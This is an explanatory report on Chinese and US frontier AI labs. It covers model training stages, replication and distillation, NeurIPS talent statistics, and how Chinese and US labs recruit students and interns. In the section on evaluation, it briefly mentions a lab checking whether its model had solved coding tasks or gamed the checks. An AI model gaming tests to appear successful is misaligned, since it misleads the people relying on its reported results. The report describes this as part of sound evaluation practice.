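# Talent Pipelines and Replication Speed in Chinese and US Frontier AI Development

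## The labs, the work and the question

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at a given date. In late 2026, companies in the United States and China make almost all of them. US companies have usually been first with a new capability. Chinese companies have usually matched it some months later, with less compute (the processing power used to train, test and run models) and, by most accounts, with younger staff. The pattern drew wide attention in January 2025, when the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released its R1 model and the chipmaker Nvidia had the biggest single-day loss of any company in US stock market history, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025). Governments and labs have since asked how the followers stay so close and whether a leader can do anything about it.

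### The labs

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three US companies competing at the frontier. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm, makes Gemini. xAI and Meta are some way behind. xAI, Elon Musk's company, makes the Grok models and appears under its newer name, SpaceXAI, in SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). Meta, which owns Facebook, makes the Llama models, which many Chinese labs used as their starting point.

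Llama was open-weight, meaning that anyone could download the trained model and run or modify it. The training data and code for open-weight models usually stay private. Most US frontier models are closed, so customers can send questions and get answers but can't download the model. Most of the leading Chinese labs publish their weights.

The Chinese field is more crowded. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of a side project at a quantitative hedge fund. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. Moonshot is the Beijing start-up behind Kimi. *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (2026) cites Kimi's July 2026 version, K3, as an example of a Chinese model promising performance close to that of Anthropic's best public model. MiniMax, another start-up, makes models for video and sound as well as text. Alibaba, the e-commerce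 and cloud group, makes Qwen, which by September 2025 was the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Seed, the AI division of TikTok's owner ByteDance, builds Doubao, which Into Asia's *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab* describes as China's most-used chatbot. Dozens of others also build models, including the food-delivery company Meituan and the phone maker Xiaomi.

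The two groups have very different resources. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development.

### How a model is made

Labs in both countries build models in roughly the same sequence of stages. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on a current model, describes these stages in some detail.

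The work starts with data. Engineers gather web pages, documents, code and images, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much of each kind to use. DeepSeek's team trained on 45 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It threw out poor machine translations and the output of weaker models because it judged that such text mostly rewords what the data already contains.

The next stage is pre-training. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct token slightly more probable. Training reduces the loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The value of −ln *p* is about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. DeepSeek adjusted the parameters once for every 100.6 million tokens, which works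 out to roughly 447,000 adjustments over the whole run. Several labs now add a further stage, called midtraining, on long documents and on records of agents at work. An agent is a model that uses software tools over many steps to finish a task.

A pre-trained model can continue a text but is not very good at following instructions, so developers improve it with post-training. This usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which is the same kind of training on worked examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the next stage, the model produces many attempts at a task, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. DeepSeek's method compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same task. If one attempt in four passes a test and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25. The successful attempt then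 counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25, and training uses these values to adjust the parameters.

Every RL task needs a problem, an environment to work in (a copy of some software project, say) and a reliable way to check the result. Building thousands of sound tasks takes a lot of work. DeepSeek's engineers report that they used no new post-training algorithm for V4.1-Flash, and they credit essentially all of the gains from post-training to better and more plentiful data and environments. Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026) describes a similar sequence of fine-tuning and RL. The general method of post-training is therefore common knowledge, and the labs compete on how well they carry it out.

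Teams evaluate the model throughout development by running it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, and comparing its scores with those of earlier versions and rivals. High scores can mislead, so *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes an open model family, also examined its largest model's successful runs on a coding benchmark to see whether the model had solved the tasks or gamed the checks. Outside testers matter for the same reason. Meinhardt and colleagues cite the US government's AI testing centre, which found that many leading models performed differently in independent tests than in their developers' own results.

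All of this depends on small experiments done before the large run. Training a frontier model ties up thousands of chips for weeks or months, so researchers try to catch bad choices beforehand. They train small models that differ in one respect, such as the mix of data, and compare them; they call such a comparison an ablation. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide based on Hugging Face's own training runs, advises changing nothing until a test has shown that the change helps. Intuition is a poor substitute for testing; for instance, adding scientific papers from a large online archive can make small models worse, even though such papers look like ideal training text. Some choices work at small scale but fail at large scale, so DeepSeek's team tested its data on a series of models of increasing size, which it calls a scaling ladder.

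These experiments cost more than the final training run. Epoch AI reports that they use most of the compute AI labs buy, at MiniMax and Zhipu as well as at the leading US labs. A lab that already knows which choices are right can therefore, in principle, avoid much of this spending. Hardly any lab starts from scratch. The first Qwen models adopted Llama's architecture, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 started from DeepSeek-V3's.

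### Who does the work

Job titles vary between labs, but four kinds of position recur. Research scientists propose changes to the method and design experiments to test them; many have a doctorate. Engineers write and run the software for data, training and testing, and keep thousands of chips busy at once. These two roles overlap, and some labs call everybody a member of technical staff instead. Interns are students who join for a limited time. Residents also have fixed-term posts, but they have typically finished their studies and want to move into AI research from a neighbouring field such as physics or software.

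Internships at the leading Chinese labs are very different from those at US labs. *ChinAI Mood* (Interconnected, 2026), an account of a tour of the Chinese labs, reports that most interns there are doctoral students who stay for a year or two and have the same access to data and compute as full-time employees. Nathan Lambert, a US researcher on the tour, writes in *Notes from inside China's AI labs* (Interconnects) that OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer internships, and that Google's interns worry about being kept away from real work.

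### What counts as copying

People use the word "copying" for several activities that need different skills and call for different countermeasures.

Replication means building a capability or method that another lab has already shown to work, with or without that lab's recipe. The replicating lab does the engineering itself and learns how the capability or method works. For example, after Google DeepMind showed AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, with little public information.

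Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, though Epoch AI considers the popular use of the word inaccurate. In the strict sense, a "student" model learns to match the full set of probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to each next token, which normally requires access to the teacher's inner workings. DeepSeek does this with its own models. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its engineers trained separate specialists in mathematics, coding and other fields, then trained a single model to match them all. An outsider who queries a closed model usually gets only its text, but can train on that. The K2-Horizon team openly trained on worked examples generated by DeepSeek and Kimi models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and in April 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives advanced a bill to restrict the practice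 by foreign companies, as White recounts in *Eight Days in China*. With either method, the student can pick up some of the teacher's abilities while its makers learn little about how the teacher got them.

Independent discovery, where two labs reach the same result without either drawing on the other, is bound to happen sometimes, since researchers everywhere read the same papers and run into the same obstacles. It is very hard to prove, because once a lab has announced a result, its rivals know it is possible, and from that alone they can judge where to put their effort. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners broke soon after the first one did. A strong claim to independence would need records showing that the work was well under way before the announcement.

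### Written and unwritten knowledge

How easily a method spreads depends partly on whether anyone has written it down. Codified knowledge is set down in papers, code or model weights that outsiders can use. Tacit knowledge is skill that practitioners have not written down and usually pass on by working together.

The learning rate sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters. In DeepSeek's published schedule, it climbs to 0.00026 over the first 2,000 steps, stays there until 28 trillion tokens, then falls to a tenth of its peak. Anyone can copy those numbers. But if the loss suddenly jumps three weeks into the run, somebody has to decide whether to wait, go back to an earlier saved copy or stop everything and look for a bug. A person who has lived through a few such jumps will probably decide better than one who has only read the report. Hugging Face's engineers call training a learning-by-doing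 discipline and expect a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that trains a model every year.

Tacit knowledge is easy to confuse with secrets. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) points out that labs describing midtraining in their technical reports rarely explain how they built, filtered and weighted the data for it. That information is presumably written down in files on the labs' servers, so a leak or theft could transfer it overnight. Tacit knowledge, such as skill at reading loss curves, moves only with the person who has it. Some of it can be written down, though, as when Hugging Face's guide turned a good deal of experience, including failed runs, into text that any beginner can read.

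### Three claims

Arguments about whether the United States can keep its lead tend to lean on three claims.

One is that frontier work relies heavily on junior researchers, meaning students, interns and recent graduates with at most about three years of work experience. Lambert writes that at all the Chinese labs he saw, "a large proportion of the core contributors are active students". This is a visitor's impression, not a count, and the Interconnected account comes from the same tour, so it adds less support than an independent one would. If the claim is right, though, a country's position depends on its universities and student visas as well as on a few hundred well-known researchers, and a rival with enough good graduates can staff a lab without recruiting anyone back from abroad. Researchers at the Hoover Institution, a US think tank, already see two separate problems for US policy: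 the country trains researchers who then leave, and China now produces frontier researchers who never pass through the United States. For a lab, the claim would mean that paying senior researchers very large sums to stay does not stop a competitor from training capable newcomers.

Another claim is that labs quickly reproduce any method known to work. The replication lag is the time between one lab showing a capability and another matching it. A fast follower is a lab that reproduces proven methods soon after others show them, instead of opening new directions. Lambert thinks Chinese labs are set up perfectly for that role, and DeepSeek's own engineers judged that V4 trailed the best models in reasoning by about three to six months. During the lag, the leading company can sell something nobody else offers and so earn back the cost of its research. Governments can also use that time to prepare,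 for example by repairing vulnerable software, before the same capability becomes available abroad, quite possibly as a free download.

These two claims lead people to the third, that a lab cannot keep its know-how to itself for long. If they are right, secrecy protects a lead for a few months at best, and a leader has to stay ahead by inventing faster or having more compute. Otherwise, guarding model weights, vetting staff and paying people to stay could protect a lead for years.

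Outsiders see the methods that rivals have reproduced but not the ones a lab has kept secret, so know-how may spread less easily than the visible cases suggest. A follower can also reproduce every method and still never catch up, because the leader keeps moving ahead. Compute may matter more than know-how. Epoch AI considers it the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, and doubts that any amount of borrowing makes up for a tenfold shortage. *Two Loops* (2026), from the US congressional commission USCC, puts more weight on sharing. It argues that China's open ecosystem lets its labs innovate close to the frontier despite their limited compute. A government persuaded by Epoch AI would focus on chips, while one persuaded by the commission would have to worry about what researchers publish, including those in its own country.

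## Where AI researchers study and where they work

The talent pipeline is the route from university through recruitment and training to work on a lab's models. It starts years before a lab hires anybody, so a country's position today partly reflects who entered its universities a decade ago. Nobody keeps a full register of the people on that route, so most comparisons of China and the United States rely on data about researchers who have published at a single conference, Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), which accepts about a quarter of submitted papers.

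The US think tank MacroPolo (2019) started these counts with papers from 2018, crediting Chinese-born researchers with only about 9% of the most elite work. It repeated the counts for 2019 and 2022 and closed in 2025. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China continued the series in *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in September 2026.

### The 2025 count

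NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors for its 2025 meeting. Ma and Yang traced 10,280 of these authors, about 40%, from first degree to current employer. Their data came from OpenReview, the site that handles NeurIPS submissions, where researchers enter their own career histories. Stan (2026) reports in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that AI coding tools helped process the histories and that people checked the results.

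These studies define a Chinese-origin researcher as someone whose first degree is from a university in China, whatever their citizenship. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026) recounts the career of Kaiming He, who studied at Tsinghua University, co-wrote the most cited research paper of this century and now has a tenured post at MIT. Under this definition, he is a Chinese-origin researcher working in the United States. Fei-Fei Li, another leading figure in the field, grew up in Sichuan but took her first degree at Princeton, so she would count as American. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* classifies Hong Kong under China, and Ma and Yang kept its rules.

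By this definition, 57% of the authors in 2025 were of Chinese origin, up from 46% in 2022, and 13% were of US origin. In 2025, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, compared with 27% and 46% in 2022. The share of Chinese-origin researchers working in China rose from 57% to 69% over the same period. The equivalent share was 89% for the United States, 77% for South Korea and 60% for Europe.

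About 39% of all authors took their first degree in China and also work there (57% × 69%). China's total share is 41%, so nearly all the researchers working there began at a Chinese university, though some went abroad for a doctorate and came back. About 12% of all authors took their first degree in the United States and also work there (13% × 89%), out of a total US share of 34%. The other 22 points, about two thirds of the US share, are people who took their first degree in another country.

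China's gain since 2022 came about equally from training more authors and retaining a larger share of them. If retention had stayed at 57%, the growth in the number of Chinese-trained authors would still have raised the home-grown share from 26% of all authors to about 32%. Higher retention added the other seven points.

### Balances that look like journeys

The study's "net gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and "net loss" of 1,729 for China are easy to misread as one year's migration. Each figure appears to be the number of people in the sample who work in a country minus the number who took their first degree there, and some of them moved twenty years ago. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the workplace shares as 34.2% for the United States and 40.6% for China. Of the 10,280 people in the sample, 34.2% is about 3,520, and the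 13% with US first degrees are about 1,340. The difference is 2,180, which matches the published gain after allowing for rounding. The same subtraction for China gives a loss of about 1,690.

The other is a ratio of 30 to 1, down from 46 to 1 in 2022. For every 30 Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States, one US-origin researcher works in China. The Carnegie Endowment presents this ratio as the balance of talent flows between the two countries, and The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) says that for every 30 Chinese researchers in the United States, only one "made the opposite journey". But the ratio is based on where researchers work and doesn't measure how many moved between the two countries in 2025.

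The drop from 46 to 30 doesn't mean much either. MacroPolo's 2022 sample had 867 authors. About 400 were of Chinese origin, and about 170 of those worked outside China. Even if all 170 were in the United States, a ratio of 46 to 1 would mean only three or four US-origin researchers in China. One more would have lowered the ratio to about 35.

### Why the published figures differ

The Carnegie Endowment now puts 46% of the 2022 authors from MacroPolo's study in the United States and 27% in China. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, by Carnegie's Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), gives 42% and 28% for the same study. Neither account explains the difference.

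The most likely cause of the difference is how students were counted. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) had one chart that followed researchers from first degree through graduate school to work, and another that showed the countries where they worked. Its coders also recorded whether each author was still a graduate student. Leaving students out of only one chart could easily shift the shares by a few points. The gap between 46% and 42% is also within MacroPolo's 7-point margin of error. The choice of figure affects the size of the US decline, which is 12 points in one version and 8 in the other, but in both the United States was ahead in 2022 and behind in 2025.

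The Economist made its own count for 2025, applying MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers by almost 4,000 authors. It also found China ahead, but by a smaller margin. The table shows both counts alongside the earlier ones, using the 2019 figures that Sheehan and Zhuang report.

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025, Carnegie Endowment | 2025, The Economist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
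| Working in China | 11% | 27% or 28% | 41% | 37% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% or 42% | 34% | 32% |
| First degree in China | 29% | 46% or 47% | 57% | 51% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | – | 13% | 12% |
| Chinese-origin researchers working in China | 37% | 57% or 58% | 69% | 68% |

Chance may explain the 4-point gap between the two counts for 2025 in the share of authors working in China, but probably not the 6-point gap in the share with Chinese first degrees. Co-authors tend to come from the same place, so the random sample of 4,000 authors on 600 papers is less precise than a sample of 4,000 unrelated authors would be. Even if it amounted to only 600 independent draws, though, chance would account for about 4 points either way. Ma and Yang's sample is much larger, but it isn't random, because they could only use authors with full career histories. If Chinese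 researchers fill in their OpenReview profiles more completely than others do, the Carnegie figures would be somewhat too high for China. The random sample therefore probably gives the more reliable estimate of the lead.

### Staying and arriving

China's retention rate rose from 37% to 69% in six years, even though most Chinese researchers who were already in the United States have stayed there and only some have returned.

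Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on MacroPolo's 2019 sample of 675 authors, 100 of whom were Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions. Six years later, 87 of those 100 were still at US institutions, ten had left for Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere, a loss of roughly 2% a year. With only 100 people, the true retention rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 92%, but official data also show high retention. The National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026) reports that about 84% of Chinese citizens who earned US doctorates in science and engineering on temporary visas were still in the country five years later, and about the same share after ten.

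Of the 87 who stayed, 41 work for US companies and 40 are professors. Of the ten who left, two founded companies, one of which is Moonshot, and two others took leading roles at large technology firms. A head count gives a founder the same weight as anyone else, so it probably understates what China gained from these ten.

Retention can be high in both countries even as the share of Chinese-origin authors working in China rises, because many newcomers join the field in China and stay there. A group of 100 Chinese-origin authors in 2019 would have had 37 working in China, 56 in the United States and 7 elsewhere. Over six years, about 6 of the 56 would return to China and one would move to a third country. If 200 younger authors joined the field and 160 of them never left China, 203 of the 300 would be in China. That is 68%, almost exactly the share in the 2025 counts, with only six people moving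 back. If 30 of the other 40 newcomers went to the United States, the group there would grow from 56 to 79. The 200 and the 160 are invented, but growth on this scale is realistic, since NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and four times as many in 2025.

The published shares fit this account. Chinese-origin authors working outside China fell from about 20% of all authors in 2022 to about 18% in 2025, but the conference more than doubled its papers, so their number has almost certainly risen. The Carnegie Endowment also found that the share of US-based authors with Chinese first degrees has risen by 4 percentage points since 2022. The Economist puts that share at roughly 35%, the same as the share with American first degrees.

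The evidence that fewer people are arriving is patchier. Stanford University's AI Index found that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States had dropped by 89% since 2017, though more still enter than leave (Fortune, 2026). But US universities had about 38,000 Chinese doctoral students in science and engineering in 2025, and the National Science Board saw little change in international doctoral enrolment from the year before. Neither figure settles the question, because the Stanford figure covers scholars from every country and the enrolment figure covers all of science and engineering. Since a doctorate takes five years or more, a fall in new admissions would also take time to show up in total enrolment. Sheehan and Zhuang call their own data on new arrivals limited.

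Returns have also increased. The Economist found that 28% of Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad were back in China in 2025, up from 12% in 2019. This is consistent with the 87 who stayed, because many people go home soon after their degree, before they would appear in a sample of researchers at US institutions. In The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Ma describes a pull from Chinese AI companies, where pay is now "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's, and a push from stricter US visa rules.

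Today's retention rate may not last, because so many of the researchers it counts are young. *China AI Atlas*, an early-stage website that works out doctoral cohorts from OpenReview profiles, lists 164 researchers in its 2015 cohort and 1,480 in its 2025 cohort. It warns that many recent graduates haven't yet had to decide whether to stay or return. Some researchers now in China will still take jobs abroad, and some now abroad are there only for a first job.

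### The universities

Chinese universities select some future AI researchers very early. Kaiming He won his place at Tsinghua with a first prize in the national physics olympiad, which let him skip the ordinary entrance examination. Tsinghua's Yao Class, which the computer scientist Andrew Yao founded in 2005, is a small undergraduate computing programme for such students. Peking University's Turing Class is similar. Undergraduate degrees in AI are newer. Carnegie Mellon University started one in 2018. China's education ministry approved the country's first 35 in 2019, and several hundred Chinese universities have since added one.

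The famous classes can't explain the totals. In The Economist's sample, Tsinghua graduates made up 4% of the authors, while Chinese universities overall supplied 51%, so more than nine in ten Chinese-trained authors took their first degree elsewhere. MIT, the leading American university, supplied 1%, and nine of the top ten universities were Chinese. A lab in China has many good universities to recruit from, which would matter a great deal if frontier work does rest on junior researchers.

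China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 2020, and the United States awarded about 500,000, according to Ma's figures as reported by 凤凰网. China has more than four times as many people, so the United States awarded slightly more per person. Most of these graduates, in both countries, will never work on a frontier model.

Doctorates are closer to the work in question. China awarded about 53,000 in science and engineering in 2022, the latest year with data, and the United States 45,000 in 2023. In engineering and computing together the figures were 30,000 and 15,000. The National Science Board adds that people on temporary visas earned 61% of US doctorates in computing and 54% of those in engineering in 2024. If the same shares held for the 15,000, only about 6,000 to 7,000 went to US citizens and permanent residents, less than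 a quarter of China's total. (The two countries classify fields differently, and none of these figures separates AI from the rest of computing.)

The number of bachelor's degrees in computing awarded in the United States rose from about 56,000 in 2014 to 122,000 in 2024, and the number of master's degrees rose from 25,000 to 91,000. Foreign students earned only 6% of bachelor's degrees across science and engineering, so the undergraduate growth is mostly domestic. Master's programs are much more exposed to changes in foreign enrollment. The number of Indian students in computing master's programs fell from 94,000 in 2023 to 43,000 in 2025. The Hoover Institution's *The 2026 US Talent Report* (2026) warns that the US advantage over China in scientific and technical talent is narrowing rapidly, and China already awards more doctorates in the relevant fields.

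Quality is harder to compare. Fortune (2025) reports that Tsinghua has produced more of the world's 100 most-cited AI papers than any other university. But according to the National Science Board, US authors still had a larger share of highly cited articles than Chinese authors across computing as a whole in 2022.

### Who the conference misses

Ma and Yang call NeurIPS authors the "Navy Seals" of the field, but there were more than 25,000 of them in one year, so the group is less selective than that label suggests. A country that leads among all these authors can trail among the very best. MacroPolo separately counted the authors chosen to give talks, roughly the top 2% of the field, and in 2022 the United States was still by far the leading place for them to work.

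A more serious problem for studying frontier models is that the conference mostly attracts academics. The top three institutions in the Carnegie ranking are all universities (Peking, Tsinghua and South Korea's KAIST). Google, which ranked first in 2022, is no longer among them. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites another count, covering all accepted papers, that places Google second behind Tsinghua, so the exact order depends on the method. A wider count of China's AI researchers shows the same pattern. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports about 52,000 researchers in 2024, of whom 3,453 were at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and 992 were at the technology company Tencent.

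The Economist gives two reasons why its own figures may overstate China's position. Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion. And leading American researchers increasingly work at labs that keep their methods secret, while Chinese companies that release their models openly have less reason to withhold papers.

Counting a fairly small number of unpublished American researchers could erase China's lead. That lead, 41% to 34%, comes to roughly 1,600 people when applied to all 25,677 authors. The contributor list for OpenAI's GPT-5 had 483 names, including staff in marketing, design and management. Three or four unpublished teams of that size would close the gap if Chinese companies had no unpublished researchers of their own, but they surely do. China does lead in conference authors, but that doesn't show which country has more people able to build a frontier model.

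The make-up of the labs may also differ from that of the conference. Of the GPT-5 contributors, 15% had any degree from a Chinese university, compared with 35% of US-based NeurIPS authors who had a Chinese first degree. Some of this gap is probably because the GPT-5 contributors include marketing and management staff. At Meta's superintelligence lab, by contrast, half of the researchers were from China, according to a leaked list. The Hoover Institution found that over half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's main papers had never held an affiliation outside China, which is consistent with the conference figures.

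Definitions can even reverse the ranking. 凤凰网 reports that Digital Science, a firm that analyses research publications, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. The edition of Stanford's AI Index that Fortune covers ranks the United States first "by far" in its number of AI researchers and developers. Including developers probably explains much of the difference, since an engineer who keeps a training run going at OpenAI or ByteDance may never publish anything. The economist Xi Chunying similarly tells Chinese readers in 虎嗅网's *中国AI真的超过美国了吗？* (2026) that the trend in the conference data is real but doesn't put China ahead in AI as a whole.

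Students make up 47% of China's active AI researchers and about 30% of those in the West, according to Digital Science's figures in The Economist. Many of those in China have therefore never held a full-time research job. Whether they go on to work on frontier models depends on how labs find and train them.

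## How labs recruit and train beginners

Students make up nearly half of China's active AI researchers, and some already work inside companies. A doctoral student at a Chinese university can spend a year or two of the degree at a frontier lab, publish papers there and then move into a permanent job. US labs also take beginners, but mostly hire them outright or put them on shorter programs.

### From doctorate to lab in China

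The student's supervisor has to agree first. Kevin Xu, who wrote the Interconnected account of the spring 2026 lab tour, says supervisors agree because no university has enough compute for talented students to try out their ideas on large models. The supervisors second them to labs that have enough, knowing that the labs will let the students publish jointly with the university. Xu's example is a paper by Moonshot and Tsinghua University on "prefill", the step in which a model reads a prompt before answering it.

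ByteDance (2024) described how its Top Seed research internship for doctoral students works when it launched the program. The researchers who will mentor interns interview applicants themselves, at any time of year. Interns get the same computing power and data as full-time employees. They spend the first two months reading, learning how the company works and looking for a research direction. Over the next four months a mentor helps them pick a topic, and they spend the rest of the year researching it. Some stay much longer, including one intern on ByteDance's *Top Seed Talent Program* page who was there for three years and published as first author at a leading computer vision conference.

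An internship at ByteDance may lead to a job offer, but the company doesn't promise one. Strong interns have another interview, and passing it doesn't automatically get them into the Top Seed scheme for new PhDs.

The student gets chips, data, a salary and a publication record from this. The supervisor gets papers that the university couldn't have produced alone. The lab gets a worker whom a good university has already selected, and can watch that person for a year or more before deciding whether to hire them. But universities may lose future academics in the longer run. Nathan Lambert reports in Interconnects that, according to students he spoke to, many of those who once considered academic careers now plan to stay in industry.

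### Why the labs want students

The labs told Xu that they rely heavily on students because large language models are too new, and change too fast, for seniority to help much. They prefer raw ability to a track record in related areas of AI, and they don't regard professors as a good source of research staff. More than one lab said that looking for ideas at academic conferences had become a waste of time because papers take so long to get through review.

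Lambert adds that improving a model means absorbing a lot of detail about the literature and the lab's own software, then finding what is holding the model back. He says students are used to learning that fast and have fewer old habits to drop. In *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, he told Shao that they also tend to have fewer family commitments and less involvement in office politics. None of this is specific to China. Lambert works at the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit where students help lead work on the language models, so he knows the arrangement well but is also inclined to think well of it.

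The labs' argument about seniority has limits. Five of the seven mentors ByteDance named in 2024 headed research teams, so its beginners learn from experienced people. Labs also pay a great deal for the right experience. *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (Wang, 2026) reports that ByteDance hired Guo Daya in April 2026 for a package that could average 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year, depending on the value of his stock options. The labs are probably discounting experience in older kinds of AI, since people who have built a leading language model are still rare and expensive.

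### How far to trust the visitors

Much of this account comes from a single trip to China, where the group spent about nine days. Lambert's schedule in Beijing included six organisations in 36 hours. Xu estimates that the group talked to researchers at about 85% of the leading labs, but he presents their remarks as composites and doesn't name the lab behind each one.

The labs also had reasons to make a good impression. Lambert told Shao that the companies are courting Western audiences and that two to four communications or operations staff usually sat in on the meetings. Some researchers had their managers in the room. Another traveller warns in Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* that the group met only a few people at each company and couldn't tell whether they were typical. The traveller also cites a Beijing News report in which an unnamed source called the visit a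 good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas.

Neither Xu nor Lambert mentions a student who waited weeks for chips or left without a job, but hosts could hide unhappy interns from visitors if they can hide rivalry. Lambert thought researchers at rival Chinese labs had nothing but respect for one another. An employee of one of the labs he had named replied to his Interconnects essay that the rivalry is real, and that Lambert may have missed it because "people did not want to show it to a visitor". The reply is anonymous, but White, who was on the same trip, heard about two teams at one company that worked on the same problem and refused to share their results.

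The evidence for the internship terms is stronger than the evidence for the atmosphere, because ByteDance had advertised long placements with equal access almost two years before the trip. However, its pages are recruitment material and feature only interns who did well. For the other labs, the claim of equal access depends on what researchers told the visitors.

### Recruitment on a larger scale

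Top Seed is one of several schemes at ByteDance. In April 2026 the company's Seed division opened its recruitment of 2027 graduates to bachelor's and master's students as well as doctoral students, and offered extra incentive pay to the best interns (ByteDance, 2026). Another program invites 100 scientists, some of them doctoral students, to work with Seed in Beijing for about six months, with applications due in September 2026. Tencent's nearest equivalent to Top Seed is the Qingyun Plan, which recruits technology students from around the world for its large-model division, according to Caixin Global's *AI Hiring Thaw Helps Relieve Tech Talent Glut in China* (2025).

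The companies' general intakes are far bigger. In March 2026 ByteDance set out to recruit more than 7,000 interns from the class of 2027, its largest drive so far, and said over 50% of interns go on to permanent jobs, as GMT8 Press' *ByteDance launches its largest ever formal internship recruiting program* (2026) reports. Tencent plans to take on 28,000 interns over three years and Baidu 21,000. Alibaba advertised 7,000 graduate jobs in August 2025, more than 60% of them in AI, according to TechNode's *China's tech giants kick off 2026 grad hiring drive* (2025). A year later, AI jobs made up more than 80% of graduate openings at Alibaba and more than 90% at Baidu, according to People's Daily's *Chinese tech giants widen AI talent hunt* (2026).

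These totals are a poor guide to how many beginners work on frontier models. Companies define an "AI job" broadly, and People's Daily itself describes a shift towards people who can combine AI with engineering, product development or knowledge of an industry. The published breakdowns are also unreliable. Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance, Other Chinese Tech Giants Vie for AI Interns* puts more than 4,800 of ByteDance's 7,000 interns in AI research and development, while GMT8 Press gives the same number for research and development of every kind. Shao puts the staff of a typical Chinese model lab at 100 to 200 people, so ByteDance has enough interns to fill at least 35 such labs.

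Companies have also begun to look for talent in schools. The financial technology company Ant Digital Technologies is teaching 12- to 18-year-olds to use AI at a pilot summer camp, the broadcaster Channel NewsAsia (CNA) reported in August 2026. Some commercial camps cost thousands of dollars (Bong, 2026, *We won't be eliminated*). CNA's *From summer camps to big salaries* (2026) links demand for the camps to the large pay premium that AI specialists earn in China, which parents hope an early start will help their children earn too.

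The camps do not affect current staffing at frontier labs, because a 15-year-old who attended one in 2026 would finish a bachelor's degree in about 2033 and a doctorate several years later. A few schemes are closer to real research training. Shopifreaks' *Tencent, ByteDance, and Geely recruit Chinese teenagers into AI camps* (2026), which summarises reporting by the news site Rest of World, describes a non-profit centre that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, helped set up in 2025. The centre takes on 30 teenagers a year to do full-time research in AI, mathematics and computer science. One lab told White that it already had high school students on its team.

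An analyst in ChinaTechNews' *China's AI Talent Race* (2026) attributes such early recruitment largely to fear of missing out. Nobody knows which skills the next generation of models will require, so companies recruit promising people before they know clearly what those people can do. Another analyst there cautions that the very large pay packages in the news are outliers. White also found that ordinary researchers in China earn fairly modest salaries.

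### How beginners get into US labs

The best known of OpenAI's several routes for newcomers is its Residency, which began in 2022 and replaced two earlier programs. OpenAI moved away from a set curriculum and instead had residents work with its teams on active projects for six months. Fortune's *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (2025) reports that OpenAI isn't looking for machine learning PhD students or staff from other AI labs, because the Residency is for people new to AI. The article presents the program as a cheap alternative to bidding for established researchers.

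In March 2026, OpenAI's *Research Scientist / Research Engineer* (2026) posting offered a more direct route. It invited undergraduates and recent graduates, especially those who had excelled in mathematics or programming contests, to join the company's research department as permanent employees. They start with a month-long bootcamp, where they learn OpenAI's tools, work with a mentor and meet various research teams, and then join one of those teams. OpenAI describes the cohort as small but gives no number.

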